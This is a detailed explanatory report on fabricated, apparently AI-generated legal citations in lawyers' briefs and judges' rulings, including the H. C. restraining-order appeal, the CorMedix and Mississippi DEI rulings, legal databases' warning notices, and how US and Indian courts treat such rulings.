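Bethany G. asked a court in Fresno for a domestic violence restraining order to protect her son, H. C., who was born in 2016, from his father, Rudy. She alleged that Rudy had recently hit the boy four times and had hit him at least once before that. Rudy denied ever abusing him. The court declined to issue a temporary order. Before the trial, child protective services opened an investigation after a doctor reported that the boy had complained of his father pushing him down. A doctor hired by Bethany examined the boy and concluded, partly from photographs, that a neck injury was consistent with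 abuse but also with Rudy's explanation. The two sides presented evidence over four days.

Rudy's lawyers then filed a closing brief with two serious errors. They cited Enrique M. v. Angelina V. (2005) 15 Cal.App.5th 788, with a quotation about what it means to disturb someone's peace. That case does not exist. A real case of the same name, decided in 2004, concerns a father's request to change a custody order and has no bearing on the point. The citation itself was suspicious, because the fifth series of the California Appellate Reports began in 2016 and could not contain a 2005 decision.

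The brief also misstated California's definition of abuse, claiming that abuse must put the victim in reasonable fear of imminent serious injury. The statute lists four kinds of abuse, any one of which is enough. One is causing such fear, and another is intentionally or recklessly causing bodily injury, or trying to. Bethany's central allegation was that Rudy had hit the boy, so a judge who followed the brief would look for fear of imminent injury when the claim was about injuries that had already happened.

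Bethany's lawyers replied that the case did not exist and that the statute did not require proof of fear. In December 2024, Judge Irene Luna ruled for Rudy and repeated both errors, almost word for word from his brief. The ruling had "Mother" in place of "Bethany" and left out the word "objectively", but it had the same typo, a missing space after a section symbol. The appeal judges took the typo as a sign that the trial court may have copied and pasted the text.

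Nine days later, her lawyers tried one more way to get the ruling corrected. They requested a statement of decision, a formal explanation of the facts and law behind a judgment. California judges must provide one if a party asks in time, and preparing it gives the judge a chance to reconsider and fix mistakes. The trial court never responded, and Bethany appealed.

The appeal court reversed the ruling on May 28, 2026, more than seventeen months after it was issued, and sent the case to a different trial judge. It did not explain why the warning had no effect. Luna may have worked from Rudy's brief without going back to the reply. Or the reply may have seemed like routine advocacy, since lawyers constantly tell judges that the other side has the law wrong. Most such complaints are matters of interpretation, but here opposing counsel named a case and said it did not exist, which a judge could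 have checked with one search. The appeal judges also did not say how Rudy's lawyers came to cite the case, and they did not mention AI in their opinion.

Because Bethany's lawyers objected in time, they could raise the error on appeal. Torres lost his appeal because his side had not told the trial court about the fake cases. But extra checking by Bethany's lawyers would not have prevented the bad ruling. That required someone in the judge's office to read their warning and look up the case.

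### When the other side catches it

Opposing counsel can catch errors that a large firm's internal controls miss. In April 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion containing false citations in a New York bankruptcy case involving Prince Global Holdings. Barago (2026) reports in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* that the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found errors and told Sullivan & Cromwell about them. Sullivan & Cromwell then reviewed its work and, on April 18, sent the court a letter that listed errors in the motion and in earlier filings and promised a corrected version. The firm wrote that it had "comprehensive policies and training requirements" for AI, but that the people preparing the motion had not followed them.

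Contacting the other lawyer first saves time and money if that lawyer is willing to correct the record. But in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a co-defendant's lawyer sent Affable's lawyer a detailed list of false citations, got no correction, and wrote to the judge. Affable's lawyer then filed more AI-generated material and gave untrue answers at a hearing. In February 2026, the judge entered a default judgment, so Affable lost without a trial.

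Courts increasingly make the careless side pay its opponent's costs of exposing bad citations. In an early example, *Gonzalez v. Texas Taxpayers and Research Association* (2025), a federal judge ordered a lawyer to cover what the other side spent asking the court to strike his error-filled brief. The other rulings in the table appear in Barago's survey.

| Case | What the opposing lawyers did | Fees |
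|---|---|---|
| Gonzalez (January 2025) | Moved to strike the brief | Costs of that motion and related work |
| Noland (September 2025) | Did not report the fabrications | None |
| Support Community v. MPH (October 2025) | Notified the filer of the defects, then opposed its request to withdraw the motion | Fees for work on the errors after their main response |
| Flycatcher (February 2026) | Warned the filer, then the judge | Permission to seek fees |
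| Montes v. Suns Legacy Partners (March 2026) | Identified fabrications in several filings and sought sanctions | Fees for finding them and for the sanctions motion |
| Williams v. Honl (April 2026) | Identified errors in an appeal brief | Just over $8,000 |
| Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty (April 2026) | One defendant asked for fees after two others had reported the errors | None for that defendant |

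Judges tend to award fees when lawyers exposed the errors themselves and documented the time they spent on them. The Oregon court in *Williams* noted that a detailed billing statement supported the fee request. The defendant in *Jimenez-Fogarty*, whose request failed, could not show specific hours spent on the fabrications and had not mentioned them in its reply.

These awards are a weaker incentive to check than they look, though, because a lawyer cannot know in advance whether a check will find a fabrication, and can be paid only if it does. If a firm checks twenty briefs and finds fabrications in one, an award may cover the work on that one, but the firm or its clients absorb the cost of checking the other nineteen.

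The chance of a better result in the case is probably a stronger motive. In *Support Community*, the judge allowed the defendant to refile its motion without the hallucinated citations but barred it from adding new authority or argument. The plaintiff then faced a weaker motion than it would have if it had kept quiet and the defendant had later found real cases to cite. The default judgment in *Flycatcher* was worth far more than any fee award. This motive is strongest when the fabricated case is central to the dispute, as in *Mata*, and weakest when it is cited for a routine proposition, as in *Dec*.

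### Is there a duty to check the other side's citations?

American courts have not imposed a formal duty on lawyers to check an opponent's citations. Hoffee and Berman (2026), in *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations*, find no apparent basis in the federal rules for punishing a lawyer who misses an opponent's fake cases, unless the lawyer repeats them in a signed filing. They add that the remark about opposing counsel in *Dec* may be dicta, meaning it was not needed to decide the case and does not bind later courts. The National Law Review likewise interprets *Dec* as not creating a formal duty. Lawyers must report serious misconduct they know about, but as the UIC Law Library explains, they don't have to investigate everything an opponent files.

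Judges increasingly talk as if lawyers had a duty to report an adversary's fabrications. Justice Valerie Brathwaite Nelson told the lawyers in *Landberg* that "it was your responsibility also to alert the court". In its written decision, the court criticised them for their silence but did not fine them. Flanagan concludes that lawyers who appear there should now expect to report such fabrications. Silence has already lost the defendants in *Noland* their fees and Torres his appeal. Barago derives such an obligation from a lawyer's existing duty to represent the client diligently. That seems the firmest basis, since the client is usually the person an undetected fabrication hurts.

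The practical argument for a duty is that opposing counsel has to read the brief anyway, usually knows the area of law and often sees the brief before the judge does. Brennan pointed out in *Dec* that lawyers can use Westlaw or LexisNexis to check the citations in an entire brief. Courts may have less time. The judge in *Elizondo* described her division's docket as one of the busiest in the country, with few resources for "ferreting out erroneous AI citations".

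But a general duty to check citations would shift the cost of carelessness from the lawyer who filed the brief to the opposing client, who did nothing wrong. It would fall hardest on people with little money, and courts would have to decide whether to excuse those without lawyers. It would create more side disputes about who should have noticed what, when Brennan already complains that false citations generate "a case within a case". Judges who knew of the duty might also take opposing counsel's silence as confirmation that the citations were sound, even when counsel had only skimmed the brief or left the reading to a chatbot.

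A narrower duty would avoid some of these problems. It could require lawyers to open the cases their response has to answer and to promptly report any fabrication they find. Those cases are the most likely to change the result, and a diligent lawyer should already be doing most of this work. The duty would not have caught the two invented cases in *Dec*, where only the lawyer who wrote the brief had a clear reason to check them.

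## How do fabrications arise inside a judge's own office?

Nobody outside chambers sees a judge's draft until it is issued as a ruling, so the parties can object to a fabrication introduced by the judge's staff only afterwards, whereas they can challenge each other's briefs before the judge rules. On July 22, 2025, lawyers in New Jersey and Mississippi objected to rulings in two unrelated federal cases. ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation* reported that both judges withdrew their rulings the next day. Three months later, both admitted that someone on their staff had used AI.

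### From draft to docket

Chambers vary, but a law clerk usually drafts the ruling to fit the judge's view of the case, often with research help from a law student intern. A second clerk may check the draft. Once the judge approves it, a staff member posts it on the docket, the court's official list of everything filed in a case, and the ruling then binds the parties.

Henry Wingate, the Mississippi judge, wrote in an October 2025 letter that every draft opinion in his chambers normally goes through "several levels of review", including a cite-checking tool (Wingate, 2025). The vendor has built AI into the tool, so his clerks verify its results.

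All these reviewers work for the same judge and want a sound ruling in reasonable time. None has an opposing lawyer's motive to look for weak authority. A clerk who edits a draft usually knows and trusts the colleague who wrote it, much as LoDuca trusted Schwartz in *Mata*.

### CorMedix: three cases that went the other way

Shareholders sued the drug company CorMedix, accusing it of misleading investors while it sought federal approval for a remedy for catheter-related infections. On June 30, 2025, Judge Julien Neals of the federal court in New Jersey denied the company's request to dismiss the suit.

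About three weeks later, Andrew Lichtman, a lawyer for CorMedix, sent the court a list of errors, which ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* sets out. Neals had cited three decisions to support letting the suit go ahead, but in all three the court had dismissed the complaint. According to his opinion, for example, *In re Intelligroup Securities Litigation* (2007) held executives responsible for signing certifications while they knew of serious failures in the company's internal controls. In fact, the court dismissed that suit and declined to infer from the certifications that the defendants knew anything. For another of the three, the opinion gave what seems to be the wrong court and year, and relied on internal emails and memos that the decision never discusses.

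Lichtman also listed five quotations that did not appear in the cases Neals cited for them. Neals attributed two more quotations to the defendants, including a claim by the chief executive to have "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". Nobody in the lawsuit had alleged that the defendants made either statement.

These were mostly misattributed citations, and a reviewer could have found the worst of them within minutes by reading how each case ended. But all three misstated outcomes supported the opinion's result, so a reviewer who expects a draft to cite supporting cases had little reason to be surprised.

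Lichtman did not ask Neals to reconsider the ruling. Neals withdrew it the next day, stating in a docket entry that it had gone out in error. By then, lawyers in another securities case had cited the ruling to their judge. They agreed to withdraw the citation after the opposing firm pointed out some of the errors.

### The intern and the ban

In his letter to the federal courts' administrative office, Neals said that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research on the opinion "without authorization, without disclosure". Chambers policy already prohibited generative AI for researching or drafting opinions, according to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations*. The intern's law school also had a strict policy against using generative AI in internships, and later told Neals so.

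A ban on AI may make fabrications harder to catch when someone breaks it, because an intern who secretly uses ChatGPT has a reason to keep hiding it. The clerks and the judge then assume that a person found and read the cases, when they might have opened every one if they had known about ChatGPT.

Neals described the release of the opinion as "human error", and both judges said that their rulings had missed the usual review, TribLive reported. That is plausible, but the dates suggest that the review of Neals's opinion was probably unfinished, or had not begun, when the opinion was released, rather than that someone confused a draft with a finished opinion. The opinion stood for 22 days before Lichtman wrote, and there is no sign that anyone in chambers noticed in that time that the wrong version had gone out. If a reviewed version had been ready, Neals could have posted it in July, but he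 filed the corrected opinion in late August, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*.

The corrected opinion again refused to dismiss the suit. This is some evidence that real law supported the result, though Neals had already announced that result and the people rewriting the opinion knew what it was.

### Mississippi: invented parties, witnesses and words

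The Mississippi ruling had a different kind of error. House Bill 1193, a 2025 state law, restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and universities. Teachers, professors, students, parents and several organisations challenged it that June in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*. On July 20, Wingate issued a temporary restraining order, an emergency order blocking the law until he could hear fuller argument.

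Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, lists the errors the appeal court later found in Judge Wingate's order. The order named eleven plaintiffs who had never been parties, including the Mississippi Library Association and the Black Student Union at Jackson State University. It also named two defendants whom nobody had sued, the commissioner of higher education and the state superintendent of education. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* that the plaintiffs had not sued these officials "in those roles". The order relied on declarations from four people who do not appear in the record and, in the appeal court's words, "may not even exist". It also said that three universities had already cancelled DEI programmes because of the law, but the record contained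 no evidence of this.

The order also misquoted the law it was blocking, attributing to it four phrases that it does not contain, including "critical race theory" and "institutional bias". The plaintiffs argued in part that the law was too vague to follow and restricted speech, so its exact words were central to the dispute.

Software that looks up cited cases would probably have missed these errors, because none of them involved case law. The clerk could have caught them by comparing the order with the papers in the case. The complaint identifies the plaintiffs and defendants, the docket shows whose declarations the parties filed, and anyone can search the text of a statute for a phrase. Wingate wrote that his clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to synthesise public information on the docket. If that was the task, the tool failed,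 and the clerk could have discovered this by opening the documents it was supposed to summarise.

### The corrected order still cites a case that doesn't exist

The state's lawyers asked for a correction on July 22, and the plaintiffs did not object. The next day Wingate granted the request in a short docket entry, removed the original order from the public docket and replaced it with a version dated July 20, although he filed it on July 23.

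Five days later, Vance and Bose (2025) reported in *AI ruling?*, an article for the news site Mississippi Today, that the replacement still cited Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk, supposedly a 1974 decision of the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit. They searched for the case and concluded that either it did not exist or the citation was wrong. The Fifth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Mississippi, later confirmed that the case does not exist.

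Two reporters found an invented case that had survived a correction in a judge's office. The state's lawyers may have missed it too. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* summarises the concerns in their motion as wrong parties, misquoted law, unsupported facts and four unknown individuals, and does not mention an invented case.

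The three rulings in the case had different defects.

| Ruling | What was wrong | Who pointed it out |
|---|---|---|
| Restraining order of July 20, 2025 | Eleven plaintiffs and two defendants wrongly named, four invented statutory phrases, declarations from four unknown people, unsupported claims about three universities | The state's lawyers, July 22 |
| Replacement dated July 20 but filed July 23 | The non-existent *Cousins* case, evidently carried over from the original | Reporters, July 28 |
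| Preliminary injunction of August 2025 | Misreadings of Supreme Court precedent, in the appeal court's view | The Fifth Circuit, October 2026 |

The injunction, which blocked the law for the rest of the lawsuit, had better evidence behind it than the restraining order. Wingate held a hearing on August 5, and his *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2025) lists people who took part, including a doctoral student and a law professor, both connected to the plaintiffs. The state called no witnesses and did only limited cross-examination. All the fabrications that Arrington and Robinson describe were in one of the two versions of the restraining order.

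### The missing original

The state soon asked Wingate to put the original order back on the docket and explain how the errors had got into it. Vance and Bose reported in *Did federal judge use AI to write order?* (2025) that the state's lawyers expected an appeal and argued that the appeal judges would need a complete record. Wingate refused on August 1 and called the errors "clerical".

In his October letter, he wrote that he removed the opinion because leaving a flawed one on the record would be confusing, and he did not want anyone, including people without lawyers, to cite it. The worry is reasonable, since lawyers had cited the CorMedix opinion within weeks. But a court can mark an order as superseded and keep it public, which is what the state had asked for. Removing the opinion also hid the evidence of what had gone wrong. The court clerk's office kept a copy, and the state had attached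 another to a later motion as an exhibit. The Fifth Circuit wrote that it was "grateful, and, indeed, lucky" to have that exhibit.

"Clerical" was also a poor description. Wingate later said he had meant that the mistakes came from failing to confirm certain information and did not affect the core legal reasoning or the result. But clerical errors are normally slips in recording something, such as a wrong date or a misspelled name. Evidence from people who may not exist and the wording of a statute are both part of the reason a court gives for its decision.

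### Who can make a judge explain?

In the week that Wingate replaced his order, a federal judge in Alabama disqualified three lawyers from a case over AI-generated citations. Judges have no one above them who routinely punishes such errors. Christina Frohock, a law professor at the University of Miami, told Vance and Bose that a judge can demand an explanation from a lawyer but "it's not true in the other direction". She expected that nobody would learn what had happened unless an appeal court insisted. Judges can face sanctions for such errors too, as Bruce Green, a legal ethics professor at Fordham, told Bloomberg Law, but it is unclear who would start the process.

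Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges on October 6, 2025. In his letter to Neals, Grassley (2025) went through the errors that CorMedix's lawyer had reported. He asked both judges whether they or their staff had used generative AI, and whether anyone had entered confidential case information into it. He also asked them to restore their original rulings to the docket.

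Both judges replied through the administrative office on or around October 21. Wingate said the clerk had entered no sealed or confidential information, and he refused to restore the original order. The committee released the letters two days later in *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, where Grassley commended both judges for acknowledging their mistakes.

### "A lapse in human oversight"

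Wingate wrote that the root cause was "a lapse in human oversight". He said the opinion on the docket was an early draft that should never have been there and had not gone through the standard review. That explains how the errors got into the original order, because a second clerk or a careful judge would have had a good chance of noticing eleven extra plaintiffs.

Wingate's explanation that he had posted "a draft opinion instead of a final one" doesn't account for the replacement. If a final, checked opinion had existed on July 20, he would presumably have posted it three days later, but the version he posted then cited a non-existent case, *Cousins*. Perhaps the replacement was the early draft with the state's complaints fixed, or perhaps it had been through the full review and the review missed *Cousins*. The first seems more likely, since non-existent cases are the easiest false citations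 for a cite check to find. Wingate did not say which it was, and his letter does not mention *Cousins*, although reporters had questioned the case twelve weeks earlier.

The correction took a day, and the state's motion had supplied a list of errors to fix. Those errors showed that the way the draft had been written was unreliable, which was a reason to distrust the sentences nobody had complained about. It is natural, though, to treat such a list as complete and stop at the end of it. Leslie's compulsory recheck in *Payne* was also incomplete.

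Who handled the correction may also have mattered. Wingate wrote in his letter that a law clerk had used Perplexity, and later that "the law clerk" updated the docket after the state's motion. If this was the same person, the clerk who wrote the faulty draft also helped manage its correction, and people are bad at finding errors in text they have already accepted.

Wingate also did not say whether he had read the draft before it went out, who posted it, or when he learned that the clerk had used AI. A judge's reading is supposed to be the last check before an order is docketed. If he read the order and approved it, that check also failed. If he did not, someone was able to issue an order blocking a state law without the judge reading the order, which would be a more serious problem than the clerk's use of AI. No independent account establishes which happened. Robinson notes that even the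 Fifth Circuit relied on Wingate's explanation of how the errors arose.

The letter to Congress about checking contains a small error. It first gives the case number correctly, as a 2025 case, but then twice gives it as a 2021 case. The error is harmless and a person probably made it, but whoever checked the letter missed it.

### The Fifth Circuit reassigns the case

The state appealed the injunction. In August 2026, ten days before the hearing, the appeal court's clerk told the lawyers to be ready to discuss whether a different judge should take over the case. *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban* (Vance and Bose, 2026) reports that Judge Jerry Smith asked the plaintiffs' lawyer, Rob McDuff, whether the use of false information from AI was not "a pretty serious matter". McDuff agreed, but said it was "not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the restraining order. One of the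 judges also asked how the court could be confident that the invented citations had not swayed the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*.

McDuff had a point, since Wingate may well have decided to block the law before the clerk started drafting, and he reached the same result in August after hearing witnesses. But an appeal court can review only the written reasons, and when some of those are invented, it has to guess how much they mattered, much as in *Shahid*.

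On October 22, 2026, the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction and told the chief judge of Wingate's district to assign the case to another judge. Smith called the proceedings "a botch job" and accused Wingate of issuing "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications". Law360's *'Grave Errors'* also quotes the opinion's phrase "extraordinarily grave errors". The court imposed no sanction and did not decide whether the law is constitutional, but it gave the next judge ten pages of instructions on how to interpret the law. Mississippi can enforce the law again while the case continues.

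The Fifth Circuit describes reassignment as an extraordinary power that it rarely uses, and its ruling was only partly a penalty for AI fabrication in chambers. Smith also held that Wingate had misread the governing law, and wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated that law "apparently to satisfy a policy agenda". An appeal court that believes this about a judge might reassign the case even if every citation were real. Kurt Engelhardt joined those passages. The third judge, Catharina Haynes, agreed only to vacate the injunction and reassign the case.

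The plaintiffs had held the injunction for about fourteen months. By Wingate's account, his own clerk had drafted the restraining order, so the plaintiffs suffered for errors that neither they nor their lawyers had made. They might have lost the injunction anyway, given how the court read the precedents, but they now have to start again before a new judge while the law is in force.

### What the two judges changed

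Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft opinion and order independently before it reaches him. Staff must also print every cited case from Westlaw and attach the copies to the final draft. He said he had taken "appropriate action" over the clerk's conduct but did not describe the action.

The printing rule is cruder than cite-checking software, but it makes a skipped check visible, since a draft with no cases attached is plainly unfinished. It should also have stopped *Cousins*, because a clerk cannot print a case that doesn't exist. The rule would not have caught the invented plaintiffs and declarations, which a reviewer can find only by going back to the court file, and it would not reliably have caught the false outcomes in the CorMedix opinion, because a clerk can print a case without reading to the end of it.

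Neals put his AI policy in writing and strengthened his review process. Broadband Breakfast's *As Judges Admit AI Drafted Faulty Orders, Sen. Grassley Demands Oversight* reports that the policy bans clerks and interns from drafting opinions with AI, and that all written work now goes through several levels of review. The ban already existed in unwritten form. Writing it down makes it harder for an intern to claim ignorance, but this intern had ignored both the judge's policy and the law school's.

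By the judges' own accounts, both chambers already had a review process that might have caught the fabrications, but they issued the rulings without it. Adding a review step does not help if a draft can still reach the docket before that step is done. Wingate's new rule partly addresses this by requiring a second clerk to review a draft before it comes to him. His letter describes no change to who may post a ruling or what they must have before posting it.

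### Bans, and judges who use AI openly

Neals's ban dismayed supporters of AI. In Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025), other judges and law professors argue that courts have more to gain by embracing the technology. A total ban is also hard to define, because AI is now built into ordinary legal software, including the cite-checking tool in Wingate's chambers. And when staff use AI openly, reviewers can tell which passages need the closest check. But a chambers that permits AI will have more AI text to check, with the same few clerks to check it. The federal judiciary's interim guidance permits AI but tells staff to verify everything it generates.

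Judges who talk about their use of AI can attract criticism even when nobody has found a fabrication. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit decided *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*, an appeal from Judge Rodriguez's ruling on Texas election law. Judge Edith Jones added a footnote about his interview with the Wall Street Journal, in which he described how he used AI in some of his work on an election case. She conceded that it was "uncertain" whether this was the same case, then quoted Grassley's warning that AI must not replace legal judgment, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) reports. Legal Tech Monitor's *A Curious Footnote Misses the Point on Judicial Use of AI* (2026) objected that the interview showed a judge using AI responsibly.

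The objection seems fair. Rodriguez volunteered the kind of information that the intern in New Jersey concealed, and if an appeal court rebukes people for being open, other judges and clerks will learn to keep quiet. Reviewers in chambers would then know even less about which drafts to distrust.

Nobody has a reliable count of rulings like Neals's and Wingate's. The administrative office told Grassley that it knew only anecdotally of incidents involving AI and the integrity of court filings, and did not track them nationally. In both 2025 cases, the errors came to light because the losing side's lawyers read the ruling closely, which the winning side has much less reason to do. The Volokh Conspiracy advises litigants to check any adverse ruling for hallucinations, which costs less than an appeal.

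## What happens to a fabrication after the ruling is issued?

A court order that cites nonexistent cases still binds the parties until a court cancels it. Somebody first has to notice the problem, object and often pay for an appeal. In the meantime, other people read the ruling, and most of them assume the judge checked it.

### Six bad precedents and two tribunals

The Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026) describes how a set of fabrications passed from one tribunal to the tribunal above it. The bank had lent money to a utilities company, and a second company, Essel Infraprojects, had guaranteed the loans. When the borrower fell behind on repayments, the bank asked the National Company Law Tribunal in Mumbai to open insolvency proceedings against Essel. The tribunal did so on August 28, 2024, appointing an insolvency professional and declaring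 a moratorium, which stops creditors from pursuing the company on their own.

Three of the six precedents the tribunal relied on did not exist. The other three citations led to real judgments, one of them under the wrong name, but the paragraphs the tribunal quoted were not in them. The bank swore that its lawyers had cited none of the six and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. If so, Essel had no chance to challenge them before the ruling came out.

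Pooja Ramesh Singh, a suspended director of Essel, appealed. She argued that a corporate restructuring had moved the liability to another company and that the bank had given up the guarantee. The appeal tribunal rejected both arguments in September 2025. Its ruling listed the six precedents as decisions the first tribunal had relied on, and nobody there seems to have looked them up. Singh's lawyer told the Supreme Court that the precedents were fake, and on July 2, 2026, the judges cancelled both rulings. The first had stood for 22 months, and for almost ten of those, a lawyer who came across the citations would have seen that two tribunals had used them.

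Lawyers also carry errors into other cases, as when they cited the CorMedix opinion to a different judge within weeks of its release.

### Varghese in the databases

American lawyers read most rulings through Westlaw and LexisNexis. Both services copy new decisions from the courts and turn the citations in them into links. In June 2023 this process picked up Varghese, one of the invented cases in *Mata*.

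Castel had discussed the invented cases by name in his sanctions ruling and attached the fake Varghese opinion as an appendix. He marked it "DO NOT CITE OR QUOTE AS LEGAL AUTHORITY", but it was now part of a published decision. In UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), a law librarian at the University of North Carolina describes spending that night refreshing both services to see how they would handle the appendix. Both loaded the full text of Varghese and added links to the citations inside it, which referred to other invented cases.

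The text was dangerous because any lawyer with a late claim against a bankrupt airline would be glad to find it. *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, by the software developer Willison, reproduces a passage in which the imaginary judges consider whether an airline's bankruptcy pauses the two-year limit for claims and answer "We agree." A watermark on the court's PDF doesn't help much if the lawyer sees the text in a list of search results.

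Within a few days, both publishers had added disclaimers and replaced the text of the fake opinion with a picture of it. Readers can still view the opinion, but the links are gone.

By June 2026, other courts had cited *Mata* 289 times according to Lexis and 265 times according to Westlaw. UNC Law Library found only one other court that had cited Varghese, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which mentioned it as a warning. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Elrod (2026) fined a lawyer $2,500 for a brief with 16 fabricated quotations. She gave Varghese as an early example of the problem and noted that the fake opinion listed one of her colleagues, Patrick Higginbotham, among its judges. So no court seems to have relied on Varghese as law in three years.

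This is good evidence that people can contain a fabrication once they have exposed it. But the conditions were unusually favourable. Varghese was notorious before it reached the databases, the judge had labelled it as fake, and the publishers reacted within days. The count also covers only court decisions, not briefs, letters between lawyers or chatbot answers.

*Fletcher* offers a little more evidence about the free archives. The lawyer, Heather Hersh, blamed her false quotations on "publicly available versions of the cases", which would mean that a public website was showing invented quotations to everyone who used it. The judges checked the summaries on CourtListener, Justia and FindLaw for every case in her brief and found none of the false quotations or claims. Two other sources she named, Casetext and vLex, are generative AI products. Elrod concluded that Hersh had used AI to write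 most or all of the brief.

### The warning notices

Westlaw and Lexis now place a notice above any decision that they know discusses fabricated authority. They leave the false citations in the text because the decision is an official record, but try not to link them to anything. Both have sometimes linked an invented case to the real one at the same volume and page. A link from the invented *Varghese* citation, for example, would lead to *J.D. v. Azar*. A reader who clicks such a link reaches a genuine opinion and may take that as confirmation unless they notice the different name.

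As of June 2026, Westlaw's notice refers to "unverified citations, likely generated by AI tools used by a party or counsel" and describes them as "not attributable to the Court". That is accurate for a ruling like *Mata*, where a judge is describing a lawyer's misconduct. It would be wrong above the original orders in the CorMedix or Mississippi cases, where the judge's own staff introduced the errors. It would be misleading above an order like the one in *Payne*, where a lawyer wrote the false citations and the judge adopted them, because readers of such an order most need to know that the court relied on the fabrications.

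The new Lexis notice avoids this problem because it does not assign blame. It refers to "unverifiable citations that may be invalid" and appears beside a red exclamation mark in a pink triangle. Lexis also plans to take users to the first suspect citation and explain whether the invented part is the citation itself, the name on a real citation, a quotation or a holding. The last two categories matter more now because, as Elrod observed, fabrications often take the form of false quotations from real cases or false claims about them. Removing a link does little about those errors, because the case is real and readers should be able to open it.

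The Lexis and Westlaw notices do not cover even all the fabrications that courts have exposed. On June 5, 2026, Lexis had its notice on 889 decisions and Westlaw had its own on 797. At about the same date, a public database of such rulings kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, listed 1,058 American cases.

| Source | Federal | State | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin's database | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
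| Lexis notices | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw notices | 645 | 152 | 797 |

The three lists probably use different criteria, and the publishers may not carry every state ruling that Charlotin has found. Still, the gap is mostly in the state courts, where Westlaw had flagged fewer than half as many decisions as Charlotin had listed. The notices are also hard to study from outside. The librarian had set up an automatic search for Westlaw's wording and did not learn that the company had changed it until the search stopped finding anything.

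The more serious limit is that a publisher attaches a notice only after a court has written about the fabrication. If nobody noticed the false citation, or one side noticed and the judge never mentioned it, the ruling looks like any other in the database. The librarian says "we are only seeing the instances when someone got caught". Under this system, the Indian appeal tribunal's ruling would have carried no warning for those ten months.

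AI research tools could spread unflagged errors further. Many of them search a database of real documents, and a language model writes an answer from the results. This reduces fabrication but doesn't eliminate it. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools of this kind, though the tools have changed since. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* quotes an example in which Lexis+ AI was asked about the opinions of Luther A. Wilgarten, a judge who never existed. It found a real case called Luther v. Locke and credited him with it.

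There the database was right and the model misdescribed the document. If a ruling contains an unflagged false citation, the model could describe the ruling accurately and still mislead the user. For example, it might correctly report that a California court had applied Marriage of Twigg in a dispute over a dog. Confirming that the ruling exists would not expose the error, so the user would have to check Twigg as well. How often this happens, if at all, is unknown.

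### What courts do with the ruling

Once someone has found a fabrication in a ruling, a court has to decide whether the ruling survives. American courts have given different answers.

| Ruling | What happened to it | Main reason | The original result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorMedix opinion | The judge withdrew it himself | False quotations and case outcomes | He reached it again in a corrected opinion |
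| *Shahid* order | Vacated | No real reasoning left to review | Open, after a new hearing |
| *Payne* order | Vacated | At least eleven bad citations in a prosecutor's draft | Open, in an order that no party's lawyer may draft |
| *H. C.* ruling | Reversed | Wrong legal test and an invented case | Open, before a different judge |
| Mississippi injunction | Vacated and reassigned | Fabrications in earlier orders and misread precedent | Open, before a different judge |
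| *Torres Campos* order | Left standing | The losing side wrote it and did not object | Final between the parties |

Withdrawing the ruling is the fastest remedy and avoids an appeal, but the judge must be willing to do it, and the same judge then writes the new reasons.

When an appeal court vacates an order, it leaves open who should have won, which suits a case like *Shahid*. The reversal in *H. C.* had a stronger basis, because misstating the definition of abuse would have been a serious error even if every case in the ruling had been genuine.

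Sending the case to a different judge addresses the risk that the first judge will look for real law to support the original ruling. It takes more time because the new judge has to learn the case. Arrington reports that the Fifth Circuit found the Mississippi case met both of its tests for reassignment. The plaintiffs could still ask the full court to rehear the appeal.

In its published opinion in *Torres Campos*, the court exposed *Twigg* as a fabrication and warned other lawyers not to rely on it. The order still remained in force between Torres and Munoz because of forfeiture.

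### If real law supports the same result

A false citation does not prove that a decision was wrong. Cancelling a correct ruling punishes the side that won, which may have had nothing to do with the fabrication. Courts in India and Canada have had to deal with this problem.

In August 2025 an Indian trial court was handling a property dispute and had appointed a lawyer to inspect the land. The defendants objected to the lawyer's report, but the court rejected their objections, citing four judgments that do not exist. On appeal, the High Court of Andhra Pradesh accepted that AI had generated all four. It told trial courts using AI tools to "remain vigilant" (quoted in Verdictum, 2026), then considered the objections on their merits and upheld the trial court's order.

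The High Court's approach has considerable merit. The court knew about the fabrications, ignored them and asked whether the result was right. Appeal courts treat many ordinary mistakes this way, and doing so here saved the parties further proceedings in the trial court.

In an interim order of February 27, 2026, in *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao*, two judges of the Supreme Court of India barred the trial court from acting on the inspection report while they considered the case. They wrote that a decision based on fake judgments "is not an error in the decision making" but misconduct. On this view the High Court had asked the wrong question, because reaching the right answer can correct an error but can't undo the harm that misconduct does to the process.

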